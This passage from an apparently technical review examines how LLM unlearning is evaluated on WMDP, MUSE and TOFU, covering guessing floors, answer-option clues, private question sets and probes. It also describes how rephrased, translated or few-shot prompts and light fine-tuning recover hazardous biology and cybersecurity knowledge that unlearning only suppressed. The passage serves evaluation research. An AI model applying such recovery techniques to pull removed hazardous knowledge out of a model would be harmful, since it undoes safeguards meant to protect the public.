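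From this one match in five, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are too few to support such a narrow range. The 95% interval for one success in five runs from under 1% to about 72%, so the share could be anything up to a third of the questions. Hu and colleagues also call the 46.1% an upper bound, which isn't strictly right, because the search can miss questions that the corpus does teach. An answer that is a number or a short command has no long word to search for, and a text can teach a fact in different words.

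They checked none of the biology matches by hand. Biology answers contain many long technical words, so some of these matches must also be accidental. But the biology corpus includes papers that the question writers worked from, so a larger share of its matches is probably genuine.

If a method deleted exactly what the cybersecurity corpus teaches, Zephyr would drop from 44% to 25% on the questions the corpus covers and stay at 44% on the others. Its overall score would fall by 19 points multiplied by the share of questions covered. If that share is 10–15%, the fall is 2 or 3 points. Even at 46.1%, it is only 9 points, which leaves Zephyr at 35%. Both estimates of the fall are probably too high, because a model usually learns a fact from many sources and can still know it after forgetting what one of them taught.

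SHRED's small drop is about what this calculation predicts. RMU's drop of 15.8 points is much larger than predicted, so RMU must have lowered accuracy on many questions whose answers were not in its forget text. Hu and colleagues say this happens because methods like RMU disrupt reasoning about a whole subject, wherever the model learned it.

Whether that counts against RMU depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If a publisher wants its articles removed, the model should behave as if it had never been trained on them, and a fall to 25% would be too large. Li and colleagues wanted to remove whole areas of knowledge, so for them it is a success when forgetting spreads beyond the corpus. Hu and colleagues accept that WMDP remains useful for measuring ability in a hazardous subject, but object that a lower score could come from lost knowledge or from wider damage.

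The objection is strongest for questions that test a skill. Li and colleagues included questions on interpreting source code and network packets, and one of the four coincidental matches asks for the output of a short program. Unlearning can make a model fail such a question only by damaging its ability to follow code, which most developers would want to keep.

Both audits come from developers whose own methods left accuracy well above 25%, and both give a reason why 25% is the wrong target. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on judgements about which questions are harmless and which matches are genuine. Those judgements would be more convincing if independent raters made them.

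### Clues in the answer options

The floor rises further if the options give the answer away. The clearest example is TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, so no model can know anything about them before training. Easley and Farquhar tested Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions about these authors without that training, and it scored more than 63%. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background. Only one of its six options has her drawing on Chile, while the others refer to subjects such as Japanese gardens or Egyptian mythology. Some of the wrong options contain words such as "incorrect" or "mistakenly". Easley and Farquhar removed the guessable questions before testing any unlearning method.

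WMDP's biology questions also contain clues to their answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Given the four options without the question, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorisation of the published benchmark seems unlikely to explain the highest score, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

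Always choosing the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology, would therefore beat the RMU version of Zephyr by about 15 points. A model that had lost its hazardous knowledge but could still use clues such as option length might score around 40%. One of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on text with most biothreat material filtered out scored 41%. Zephyr's score of 31.2% after RMU suggests that the method also disrupted how the model compares options, unless Zephyr never used the clues. Testing Zephyr on the options alone, before and after unlearning, would show which explanation is right.

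A right answer without the question doesn't always come from a clue in the options. If the four options are statements about queen bees and only one is true, a beekeeper could pick it without reading the question. Llama 3.3 70B knows a lot of biology, so part of its 54.7% must come from knowledge. The longest-option rule uses no biology, so its 46% is stronger evidence that the options contain clues.

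To limit the problem, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. Three models guessing at random would all be right on about one question in 64, or 20 of the original 1,273, so the options for nearly all of the 405 must have contained clues to the answer. The published scores imply that the three models answer 27% to 34% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone. That is close to chance, but partly because the same three models' answers determined which questions were removed, and another model might find clues that these three missed.

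A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text scored 52.8% on the full biology set, 73.3% on the 405 removed questions and 43.2% on the cleaned set. Clues may not explain the whole 30-point gap between the removed questions and the cleaned set, since questions that three models can answer without reading them probably also concern better-known facts. Cleaning also makes scores slightly less precise, raising the standard error of a guesser's score from 1.2 points to 1.5.

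The second version they built is a fill-in test of 1,076 questions, which hides the options from the model. The software gives the model the question followed by one candidate answer, records how probable the model finds that answer, and repeats this for the other three. If an answer a has n tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to wₙ, its score is

s(a) = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | question, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

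and the candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n matters because each extra word lowers the total, so short answers would otherwise have an advantage. The model cannot compare lengths or rule out options, since it never sees them side by side. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options, and left them out.

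Neither version removes every clue. The cleaned set may still contain questions in which one option echoes the question, because a model shown only the options can't detect the echo. The fill-in format doesn't prevent this either. If a question mentions a novelist's Chilean background, a model will probably assign a higher probability to an answer about Chile than to one about Japanese gardens.

In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology forget corpus with false information, expecting that training on it would further reduce their filtered models' knowledge. Instead, the models' scores often rose. The researchers speculate that training on biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. If they are right, a rise in WMDP accuracy after further training doesn't prove that a model has learned or recovered any true facts.

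### Repeated questions and thin coverage

The filter that produced the cleaned set checks each question separately, so it would leave near-duplicates in place. For example, one beekeeping question might ask which bee lays the eggs, and another what the queen does. Near-duplicates don't change the score expected from guessing, and they make a measured score only slightly less precise. If a fifth of the questions came in pairs that a model always got right or wrong together, the score's standard error would grow by about 10%.

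Duplicate questions do more harm when researchers split the benchmark. In a random split into halves, a question and its duplicate are separated about half the time, so a developer who tunes on one half has already used some of the facts that the other half tests. Similarly, if a researcher retrains a model on some questions and tests it on others, a fact that appears in both sets makes new learning look like recovered knowledge. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used a deduplicated version of WMDP for a retraining test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024).

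Repeated questions also reduce the number of facts a question set covers, and coverage may be thin even without repeats. O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology forget corpus has 24,453 documents, or about 19 for every WMDP biology question.

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, directly measured coverage for MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can unlearn news articles and books. They used software to turn the text into facts, each made of two names and a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". They counted a fact as covered if both its names matched names in MUSE's questions. They excluded facts that appeared in both the forget text and the retain text, since a model should keep those.

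| Forget text | Facts found | Facts covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all facts | 24,763 | 193 | 0.78% |
| News, without shared facts | 16,912 | 102 | 0.60% |
| Books, all facts | 41,123 | 2,922 | 7.11% |
| Books, without shared facts | 27,254 | 473 | 1.74% |

The percentages are rough. When Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The matching rule is also loose, because a question can mention two names without asking how they are related.

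A benchmark that covers few of the relevant facts can still give an accurate score if those facts are chosen at random, just as a poll of a tiny share of voters can be accurate. But benchmark writers don't pick facts at random, and a developer may tune a method until it does well on the facts they picked. An average score also doesn't show whether the most dangerous knowledge is gone. A method could remove 99% of a corpus and leave the one procedure that a malicious user needs, and a small test would probably miss it.

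Jiang and colleagues generated 69,609 new questions from the news facts to see how much MUSE's 100 questions had missed. They stress that the new set exposed 4,688 remembered answers in the original model, against 33 with MUSE, but most of that increase comes from asking about 700 times as many questions. Comparing the effect of unlearning on the two sets is more informative. One method, which trains the model to get the forget text wrong while limiting changes elsewhere, cut remembered answers by 45% on MUSE's questions but only 21% on the new ones. When the researchers counted answers with the right meaning instead of the exact words, the cuts were 84% on MUSE's questions and 8% on the new ones. A model might give some of the remaining right answers without training on the articles, and how many is unknown.

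About a third of the facts in the forget text also appeared in the retain text, and for the books these shared facts made up 84% of the facts that MUSE's questions covered. They matter for the floor too, because a model that forgot exactly what it should would still know them and ought to keep answering many of MUSE's questions correctly.

### What the loss of virology suggests

Research papers on dangerous viruses also contain a lot of ordinary virology, and RMU appears to have removed that too. Corrected for guessing, Zephyr's MMLU virology score fell from about 37% to about 1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much" and describe the lost material as introductory. They distinguish general knowledge, which an unlearning method should preserve, from the expert knowledge that WMDP tests and the weapons knowledge they most want removed.

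A method that removed only expert-level knowledge would have left the virology score near its original 52%. It would also have left the WMDP biology score somewhat above 25%, because a model that still knows basic virology can answer the easier questions and rule out some wrong options on others. RMU brought both scores close to chance, which looks more like suppressing a whole topic than removing particular facts.

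The pattern for cybersecurity is similar but weaker. After correction for guessing, the model's MMLU computer security score fell by about half, and its WMDP cybersecurity score is at or below the estimated floor. Together, these results suggest that RMU also removed some harmless cybersecurity knowledge.

However, many of MMLU's virology questions may touch on knowledge that a cautious developer would want to remove, in which case part of the virology loss is what unlearning should produce. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their own test of harmless biology because its topics overlap so much with WMDP's. To measure how much of the loss was unnecessary, researchers could rate the MMLU questions for hazard by hand, as Easley and Farquhar did with their cybersecurity sample, and then score the unlearned model on only the harmless ones.

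## Tests on unpublished and newly written questions

Dropping the harmless and guessable questions would improve WMDP as a test, but developers have had access to the remaining questions since 2024. A more direct check is to give the unlearned model new questions that were not used to develop the method but cover the same subject in the same four-option format. If the method works only on the old questions, the model should score higher on the new ones.

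### The 122 withheld questions

While building WMDP, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that gave away sensitive information and kept them private. They had asked subject experts to flag such questions, and two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question.

Because WMDP is public, it can't ask about the most dangerous material. It asks instead about knowledge that leads up to that material, resembles it or forms part of it. A model could therefore fail WMDP after unlearning and still know the dangerous material. The private questions come closer to that material, so they test whether unlearning removes that knowledge too.

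The first release of the paper gives results for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after CUT. The revised paper gives them only for Zephyr-7B, with RMU. Both show the scores in a chart. The text of the first release reports only that each model's accuracy on the private set was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. In that release, accuracy on the public questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi. Matching scores on the private set would mean that Zephyr answered about 80 of the 122 questions correctly before unlearning and 36 after, and Yi about 93 and 38.

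A fall from 80 to 36 is about six standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. Before unlearning, the models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, so the later comparison is fair.

The result is good evidence that the models had not merely learned to fail particular published questions. But that was the least likely way for CUT and RMU to have fitted the benchmark, because they never trained on questions. Choosing settings by WMDP score is a more likely way, and luck in that choice would lower the public score by only 3 or 4 points. The private set is much too small to show a gap of that size, since its scores have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The private score would have to be about 12 points higher than the public one for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

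The private questions also differ from the public ones in little except wording. They came from the same writing process, and Li and colleagues scored both sets by which of four answer letters the model rated most probable. A model that failed on anything resembling virology would fail on both sets. Li and colleagues don't say whether the biology forget corpus includes the papers behind the private questions. If it does, the unlearning method used the text that answers those questions, though not the questions themselves.

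Li and colleagues withheld these questions because they were sensitive, not to get an independent sample. If accuracy had been higher on the private set, nobody could have told whether the method had overfitted to the public questions or had failed on more dangerous material. Also withholding a random sample of ordinary WMDP questions would have separated the two explanations.

### A probe trained on half the questions

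An unlearned model might know an answer without choosing it, so Li and colleagues also looked for the answers inside the model. They used a linear probe, which takes the list of activations h that a layer produces for a question and computes four scores, one per option:

scores = W·h + b

The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. The weights W and b come from training on questions with known answers. For every layer of the unlearned Zephyr and Yi models, Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

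Testing on the other half is essential because a probe can fit its training questions perfectly and still do no better than chance on others. Zephyr's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a probe has over 16,000 weights, while half of the first release's biology set is only 760 questions.

Choosing the best of Zephyr's 32 layers can add up to 3 points to a probe's score by luck, and near-duplicate questions on both sides of the split would also inflate it. The scores were close to chance anyway, which strengthens the result. The small training half, however, could have lowered the scores, because a probe may need more than a few hundred examples to find a faint signal. Training the same probe on the original model would test this. If the probe predicts the answers easily there, it had enough examples.

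Li and colleagues concluded that CUT does more than hide the information superficially, but the way the method works makes that hard to establish with a probe. CUT and RMU change the weights of only three neighbouring layers, and in Zephyr the last of them is the seventh. Their further tests showed that CUT worked by making activations on hazardous text much larger and that the direction of the change hardly mattered, which is why RMU could replace the novice direction with a random one. From the seventh layer on, the probe therefore reads activations that the method has distorted. The later layers still have their original weights, and a failed probe can't show what those layers would do with normal input.

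### Economics, law and physics

The private set tests whether one model's forgetting extends to other biology questions. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues ran RMU on economics, law and physics, which tests whether the method works on other subjects. These questions come from MMLU, which is years older than WMDP, so RMU's success on them can't be due to the habits of WMDP's question writers.

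The textbooks that supplied the forget text ranged from high school to graduate level, and Li and colleagues removed most of the equations and exercises. For each subject they also picked a closely related one that the model should keep.

| Subject to forget | Accuracy before | After RMU | Related subject to keep | Before | After RMU | All of MMLU after (58.6% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
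| Economics | 60.2% | 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| Law | 56.7% | 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| Physics | 38.8% | 27.0% | College and high-school mathematics | 34.6% | 29.2% | 57.1% |

The forget scores are all within 3 points of chance, so RMU works on more than WMDP. Physics is the weakest of the three cases because Zephyr's accuracy there, corrected for guessing, was only about 18% before unlearning, so there was little for RMU to remove.

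The scores on related subjects are more troubling. Zephyr's raw mathematics score falls only slightly, but after correction for guessing it falls from about 13% to 6%. Part of that fall may be due to chance, because the two mathematics tests have 370 questions in total. The fall in jurisprudence is too large to be due to chance.

This damage barely shows in the MMLU average. Jurisprudence has 108 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so if the average counts every question equally, a 34-point fall there lowers it by about 0.3 points. The law questions that the model was supposed to forget make up nearly 12% of MMLU and account for about 3.4 of the 4.1 points lost. For economics, the questions it was supposed to forget account for only about 1.5 of the 3.6 points lost, and the other 2 points come from subjects that should have been left alone. A developer who reports only the MMLU average would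 therefore rate law as the worst case, although unlearning economics did more damage to other subjects.

These experiments have the same limit as the private set, since they also use four-option questions and the same scoring. Li and colleagues also don't say how they chose the settings for the three subjects. If they picked the ones that gave the best MMLU scores, the results show that RMU can be tuned to a new subject, but not that it works there without tuning.

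### Tuning on one part and reporting on another

Thaker and colleagues trained a filter on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions, which allows a direct comparison between questions a developer has used and questions they haven't. They published the filter's scores on the held-out half and on the whole set. If the halves are equal in size, the score on the training half can be calculated from those two.

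| Test | Original model | Filter, training half | Filter, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8% | 41.6% | 34.8% |
| MMLU overall | 58.1% | 57.3% | 54.1% |

In all three subjects, the score is slightly higher on the training half. If the filter had memorised the hazardous questions, it would block more of them in that half, and the score there would be lower. Even the 7-point gap in chemistry is within sampling error, because each half has only 204 questions. So there is no sign that the filter's success on hazardous questions depends on having seen them.

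The filter lowered the model's accuracy by less than a point on the harmless MMLU questions it had trained on and by 4 points on the new ones. With about 7,000 questions in each half, the gap between these drops is nearly four standard errors. If the model guesses whenever the filter blocks a question, the filter wrongly blocked about 2% of the harmless questions it had seen and 12% of those it hadn't. Scoring the filter on its training questions made it look more precise than it was, and testing it on only new hazardous questions would not have revealed this.

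Recent work has added little evidence of this kind on hazardous subjects. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), which concentrates unlearning on the most informative words of a text, measures forgetting by accuracy on the public biology and cybersecurity questions and retention by MMLU. In its TOFU experiments, it tunes an extra setting for its own method, a temperature, and keeps the value that performs best. Such selection is ordinary practice, and it is why a second set of questions is desirable.

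The closest thing to a newer held-out test covers general facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE, a set of training texts and questions for removing real-world knowledge. Training uses direct questions and their reversals, and the test adds indirect questions that take several steps of reasoning and were not used in training. If the fact to forget is that Anna founded a town's beekeeping society, a direct question would ask who founded the society and a reversed one would ask what Anna founded. An indirect question might ask in which country the society's founder was born. Answering it requires the link between Anna and the society, so a model that has only learned to fail the first two questions can still answer it.

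SUITE also marks in detail which facts a model should keep. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* argues that without such marking, a benchmark can't distinguish real forgetting from suppression, or real retention from collateral damage. The losses in jurisprudence and virology are examples of this problem. WMDP has no such marking for the border between ordinary and hazardous biology. To add it, experts would have to judge each fact, which is harder for facts about a virus than for facts about a beekeeping society.

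### How to divide a question set

A developer who tunes on some WMDP questions and reports results on others has to decide whether the second group needs only new questions or new sources too. Suppose three questions come from one article on swarming. A random split will often put two of them in the tuning set and one in the reporting set. The reported question is new, but the developer has already chosen settings that work on that article.

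Dividing the questions by fact is better, because it keeps together questions that ask for the same answer in different words. Retraining tests depend on this, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes several that score the model on held-out facts. Dividing by source document is stricter, because it keeps every question from one article on the same side. The developer can then also delete the articles behind the reporting questions from the forget text, so that a low score on those questions would show that forgetting had spread to articles that were not used for unlearning.

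After removing near-duplicates, the developer should group the remaining questions by source and randomly assign the groups within each topic to the tuning set or the scoring set, so that both sets cover the same topics. This works poorly for small topics. WMDP has 298 cybersecurity questions on network packets but only 20 on reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker gathers information about a target. An even split would leave ten reconnaissance questions in each set, which would provide almost no information.

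Grouping questions by source requires a record of where each one came from. That is feasible for biology, where many questions came from published papers. For cybersecurity, Hu and colleagues found that many questions depend on knowledge outside the forget corpus, so the corpus can't show where they came from, and the questions would have to be grouped by the fact they test.

The developer needs some questions for tuning, because RMU's settings don't carry over from one model to another. In the revised paper, RMU pushes on the activations with a strength of 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for Yi and Mixtral. But after choosing the settings, the developer should score both the original and the unlearned model only once on the reporting questions.

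The same division can show how broadly a method makes a model forget. The developer would leave half of the source articles out of the forget text and compare the unlearned model's scores on questions from the two halves. If both scores fall to chance, the method suppresses the subject as a whole. If only the score on questions from the included articles falls, the method removes little beyond the content of those articles.

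Li and colleagues suggest drawing future questions from papers published after a model's training data end, so that a model can't succeed by remembering the paper. That suits a test of reasoning, but a model has nothing to unlearn about a paper it never read. Such questions would be more useful for estimating how well a model scores without the relevant knowledge. If a model that can't know the answers still scores 35%, the 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing come from clues in the options and from general knowledge, and the unlearned model's score should be compared with 35%.

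The new questions can measure forgetting only if they cover facts that the original model knows. Keeping only the questions it answers correctly would still include some lucky guesses. Of the 63.7% that Zephyr got right in biology, about 12 points would be guesses if it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. About a fifth of the selected questions would then be ones it never knew, and the model would seem to have forgotten something even without unlearning. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would remove most of these lucky guesses.

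### What a private set costs, and who could hold one

When a developer splits a public benchmark into one half for tuning and one for reporting, readers have to trust that the developer never looked at the reporting half. A private question set removes the need for that trust but requires trust on other points.

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly because they thought existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities held back research by being private and covering a narrow range of threats. The audits of WMDP support their objection to private testing, since outsiders found the harmless cybersecurity questions and the giveaway options only because they could read the questions. The 122 private questions came from the same process and may well have the same faults, but no outsider can check.

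The holder could publish the results of some checks without revealing any questions. It could report how often the longest option is correct, how well a named model scores when it sees only the answer options, how many source papers the questions draw on, and what share of the questions independent raters consider harmless. For other checks, it could let a few vetted auditors read the set.

Cost is the main limit on the size of a private test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between public and private accuracy near chance, a private set would need about 1,400 questions, slightly more than the whole public biology set. Detecting an 8-point gap would take about 320. The first release of WMDP cost over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or at least $48 each. At that rate, 1,400 questions would cost about $67,000. Questions on more sensitive material would probably cost more because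 they need more expert review and secure handling.

Small sets also become unreliable faster with repeated use. If a holder scores five equally good configurations on 122 private questions and the developer publishes the lowest result, luck alone would make that result about 5 points too low. Choosing the lowest of a hundred configurations would produce a smaller error than this on the 1,273 public questions, but an error of about 10 points on the private set. These figures assume independent errors, and the effect would be smaller for related configurations. A holder can limit the problem by allowing one submission per method, rounding scores, or reporting only whether a model is within some distance of its public score.

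Questions can also leak outright. WMDP is meant mainly for models that users reach through a company's servers. If the holder sends its questions to those servers, the company receives all of them. If the company sends the model to the holder, it gives up its most valuable property. The holder's staff might instead run the test on the company's premises, on machines that keep no record of the questions, which could be a workable compromise. The holder would still have to assume that some questions had escaped and replace them from time to time, because leaked questions can't be recalled. WMDP shrank from 4,157 to 3,668 questions between its two releases, and anyone who downloaded the first still has the questions that were dropped.

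A government institute or an independent evaluator would be a better holder of the private questions than Li and colleagues, who created the benchmark, provided it had staff who could judge the biology and the legal authority to keep such material. Li and colleagues have the questions and the experts, but they also invented RMU, so in the private test they were evaluating their own method. A company that develops models would have the same conflict of interest.

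Independent test questions would matter more if the score had consequences. Li and colleagues suggest that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could be flagged for closer examination, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help from it. A company could avoid that examination by tuning its model to score low on the public questions, so a regulator who adopted such a threshold would need questions the company had never seen.

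## Tests that ask for the same facts in other words or formats

If an unlearning method disrupts a model only when a question has four lettered options, the model could fail every new multiple-choice question on a forbidden subject and still have the knowledge. ECO's filter, which relied on one word in the line above each question, was an extreme case of fitting to a format. New questions in the same format can't reveal this kind of fitting, so researchers have also asked unlearned models for the same facts in other ways.

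### One fact, four kinds of question

Suppose a model should forget that a honeybee has five eyes. A multiple-choice question might offer 2, 4, 5 and 8 as answers. The model only has to recognise the right number, it can rule out unlikely ones, and it will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. A fill-in question gives the sentence "A honeybee has ___ eyes" and asks for the missing word. The model has to produce the word itself, but the sentence closely resembles the text it learned from. (O'Brien and colleagues' fill-in version of WMDP is easier, since the software supplies the four candidate answers.)

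A short-answer question such as "How many eyes does a honeybee have?" leaves the wording of the reply open. Lucky guesses are rarer, but a model that refuses or rambles will fail even if it knows the fact. An indirect question might be "How many more eyes does a honeybee have than a person?" The model has to recall the fact, subtract, and reply "three", a word that the forgotten sentence doesn't contain. It can also get the subtraction wrong, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of forgetting than a right answer is of remembering.

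Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much forgetting carries over from one format to another. They trained models to forget 200 famous people and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell in each format. One method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about a person. It cut the probability by 58% on short-answer questions, which look most like its training examples, by 34% on fill-in questions and by only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on text about the person, cut it by 49% on fill-in questions and 20% on multiple choice.

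Ye and colleagues explain the second result with the example of the novelist Stephen King, who was born in 1947. Training makes the word "1947" less likely to follow his name, but it does not make the letter A less likely. If A is the label for 1947 in a multiple-choice question, the model can still choose it.

The percentages exaggerate the differences somewhat. A model that starts out 90% sure of the right letter and ends up guessing has lost only 72% of the original probability, while complete forgetting on a short-answer question can mean a loss of nearly 100%. Adjusting for this would raise the 5% to about 7% and the 20% to about 28%, still well below the figures for the other formats. Thaker and colleagues cite a similar case in which a model trained on sentence completions to forget the Harry Potter books still answered multiple-choice questions about them accurately.

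For methods like these, multiple choice is the harder test to pass, so a near-chance score on WMDP would be fairly impressive. It may be an easier test for other methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP using both multiple-choice and open questions, and concluded that multiple choice often overstates success. Multiple choice can also hide damage, since NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, can leave a model with good MMLU accuracy while harming what it writes in its own words.

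According to their inventory of earlier evaluations, seven of the twelve methods had previously been tested for forgetting on WMDP, all with multiple-choice questions only.

### Altered versions of the WMDP questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, kept the multiple-choice format but presented the questions differently. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU reverses ordinary training on the forget text to make the model worse at predicting it, and uses a second loss to keep the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

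They adjusted each method's settings until a saved version of the model scored below 20% on the unlearning benchmark, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. This took about ten training runs for each combination of model, method and subject. For Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, they instead used the model that Li and colleagues had released.

The 20% threshold is a strange target, because a model that scores that far below chance is usually failing to write answers or avoiding correct ones. The tuning rule therefore favoured models that often write no usable answer, and their scores can rise most when a different prompt gets them answering again.

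Doshi and Stickland then tried roughly forty altered versions of the questions. Some were reworded, some were translated, and some used example prompting, in which the model first sees five answered multiple-choice questions on another subject. For each model, they report the version that produced the highest score. If a model guessed on every question, the best of forty scores would be almost 3 points above the 25% expected by chance, assuming independent errors.

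Their scoring also differs from Li and colleagues' top-logit scoring because the model has to write one of the four letters, and anything else counts as wrong. The same RMU version of Zephyr scored 31.2% on biology in Li and colleagues' test and 14.6% in this one. Giving the model credit for a random guess on every unanswered question would raise the 14.6% to about 30%, so nearly all of the gap comes from how the two tests treat missing answers.

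Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on the questions the model answered. Dividing the overall score by that accuracy gives the share of questions answered, which the table below includes.

| Subject, model and method | Score, standard question | Share answered | Accuracy when answered | Best score, altered question | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 27% | 68.9% | 22.0% | 36% | 60.5% |
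| Biology, Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% | 27.4% | 78% | 35.0% |
| Biology, Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% | none counted | – | below 35% |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, LLMU | 14.3% | 22% | 64.2% | no rise | – | – |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, RMU | 10.6% | 27% | 39.8% | 24.1% | 65% | 37.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, LLMU | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% | 17.8% | 38% | 46.8% |
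| Cybersecurity, Llama, RMU | 6.0% | 18% | 33.6% | none counted | – | below 35% |

The original Zephyr model scored 66.3% on biology and 42.0% on cybersecurity, and the original Llama model scored 71.0% and 46.6%. Doshi and Stickland disregard any altered version on which the model gets fewer than 35% of its answered questions right, because they consider that too close to guessing. No version reached 35% for Llama with RMU, so they count the unlearning as successful in that case.

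They report in their introduction that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1750%. That figure is for Llama with LLMU on cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. The rise isn't recovered knowledge. The final score is still below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and a prompt that only made the model pick letters at random would have raised accuracy by 2400%. The percentage is so large because the model originally answered only about 2% of the questions, which put its starting score near zero. With the altered prompt it answered 38%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was slightly lower than before.

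Zephyr with RMU shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its biology score rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, which only brought it back to chance. With credit for guesses on the unanswered questions, the score would have risen from about 30% to 33%, and choosing the best of forty versions could produce that change by luck.

The rise for Llama with LLMU on biology is different. The score went from 3.0% to 37.4%, well above chance, and with the same credit for guesses it would have gone from about 27% to 43%. After correction for guessing, the model showed knowledge of about a quarter of the answers, compared with almost none on the standard questions and about 61% for the original model.

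The most telling figure in the table is for Zephyr with LLMU, whose score barely rose. It scored 18.5% on the standard biology questions, which looks like complete forgetting, but it was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered. The original Zephyr got 66.3% right overall. The unlearned model answered only about 340 of the 1,273 questions, and these may have been easier than the rest or may have contained clues in the options. But guessing would not get 69% of 340 four-option questions right. Even if the model knew nothing about the questions it left unanswered, it must have known around 200 answers, or 16% of the total. This calculation requires only the standard prompt and a count of how many questions the model answered.

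LLMU's models may have answered so rarely because they learned to go silent on hazardous topics, or because the training broke them. Doshi and Stickland measured perplexity on ordinary web text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step. Zephyr's perplexity was 7.9 before unlearning, 8.5 after unlearning WMDP with RMU, and about 30,000 after LLMU. A model in that last state has trouble writing anything, so its failure to write an answer letter is little evidence of what it knows about biology. LLMU also lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 14 points in the WMDP biology tests and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17.

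In a separate experiment, Doshi and Stickland tried to remove all of biology, using Wikipedia articles as the forget text and ten MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and nutrition, as the test. Llama with RMU was less resistant to altered prompts here. An altered prompt raised its score from 13.6% to 37.6%, and it was right on 42.4% of the questions it answered. Llama's resistance to altered prompts after RMU can therefore depend on the forget text.

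Finally, they trained the unlearned models further on general web text. WMDP biology scores rose to 66.2% for Zephyr with LLMU and 65.7% with RMU, and to 72.7% and 72.0% for Llama, all within 2 points of the original models' scores. Cybersecurity scores also recovered. Llama with RMU recovered completely, although none of the altered questions had produced a useful score from it. General web text is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers to expert biology questions, so they probably still had the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach the model to filter harmful questions without removing the information.

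Holding up under altered questions doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the facts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods and found that only some hold up under altered prompts.

### How rewording affects ordinary models

Doshi and Stickland don't report how the original models score on the altered questions. This makes their results harder to interpret, because rewording or translating a question can change its difficulty for any model. If the original Llama scored only 50% on the altered biology questions, the unlearned model's 37.4% would be much closer to the original's score than a comparison with 71.0% suggests.

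*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the missing control. Two AI models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek 3, each reworded every MMLU question, leaving the answer options unchanged, and 27 open models answered the original and reworded questions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 54.9% on one reworded set and to 55.1% on the other. Across all 27 models, the average falls were 2.15% and 1.87% of the original number of right answers, or a little over 1 point for a model that scores 60%.

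The falls are small but consistent. With Claude's rewording, 22 of the 27 models did significantly worse, according to a test that compares each model's answers question by question. Larger and more accurate models tended to lose more. Newer commercial models weren't immune either, and GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6% to 88.4%. (For two open models, the published accuracies show falls of 10 to 12 points, but the counts of right answers beside them imply falls of less than 2, so the accuracies are probably misprints.)

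Cohen-Inger and colleagues take the falls as a sign that models have fitted the benchmark's wording. Some of the fall may come from errors in the rewording. They checked the new questions with a similarity measure, a second AI model and human reviewers, who looked at about a fifth of MMLU. But in one of the six examples they print, the original question divides seven by the reciprocal of a number, and the rewording divides seven by the number itself. If errors like this made 2% of the questions unanswerable, they would account for a fall of about 1 point.

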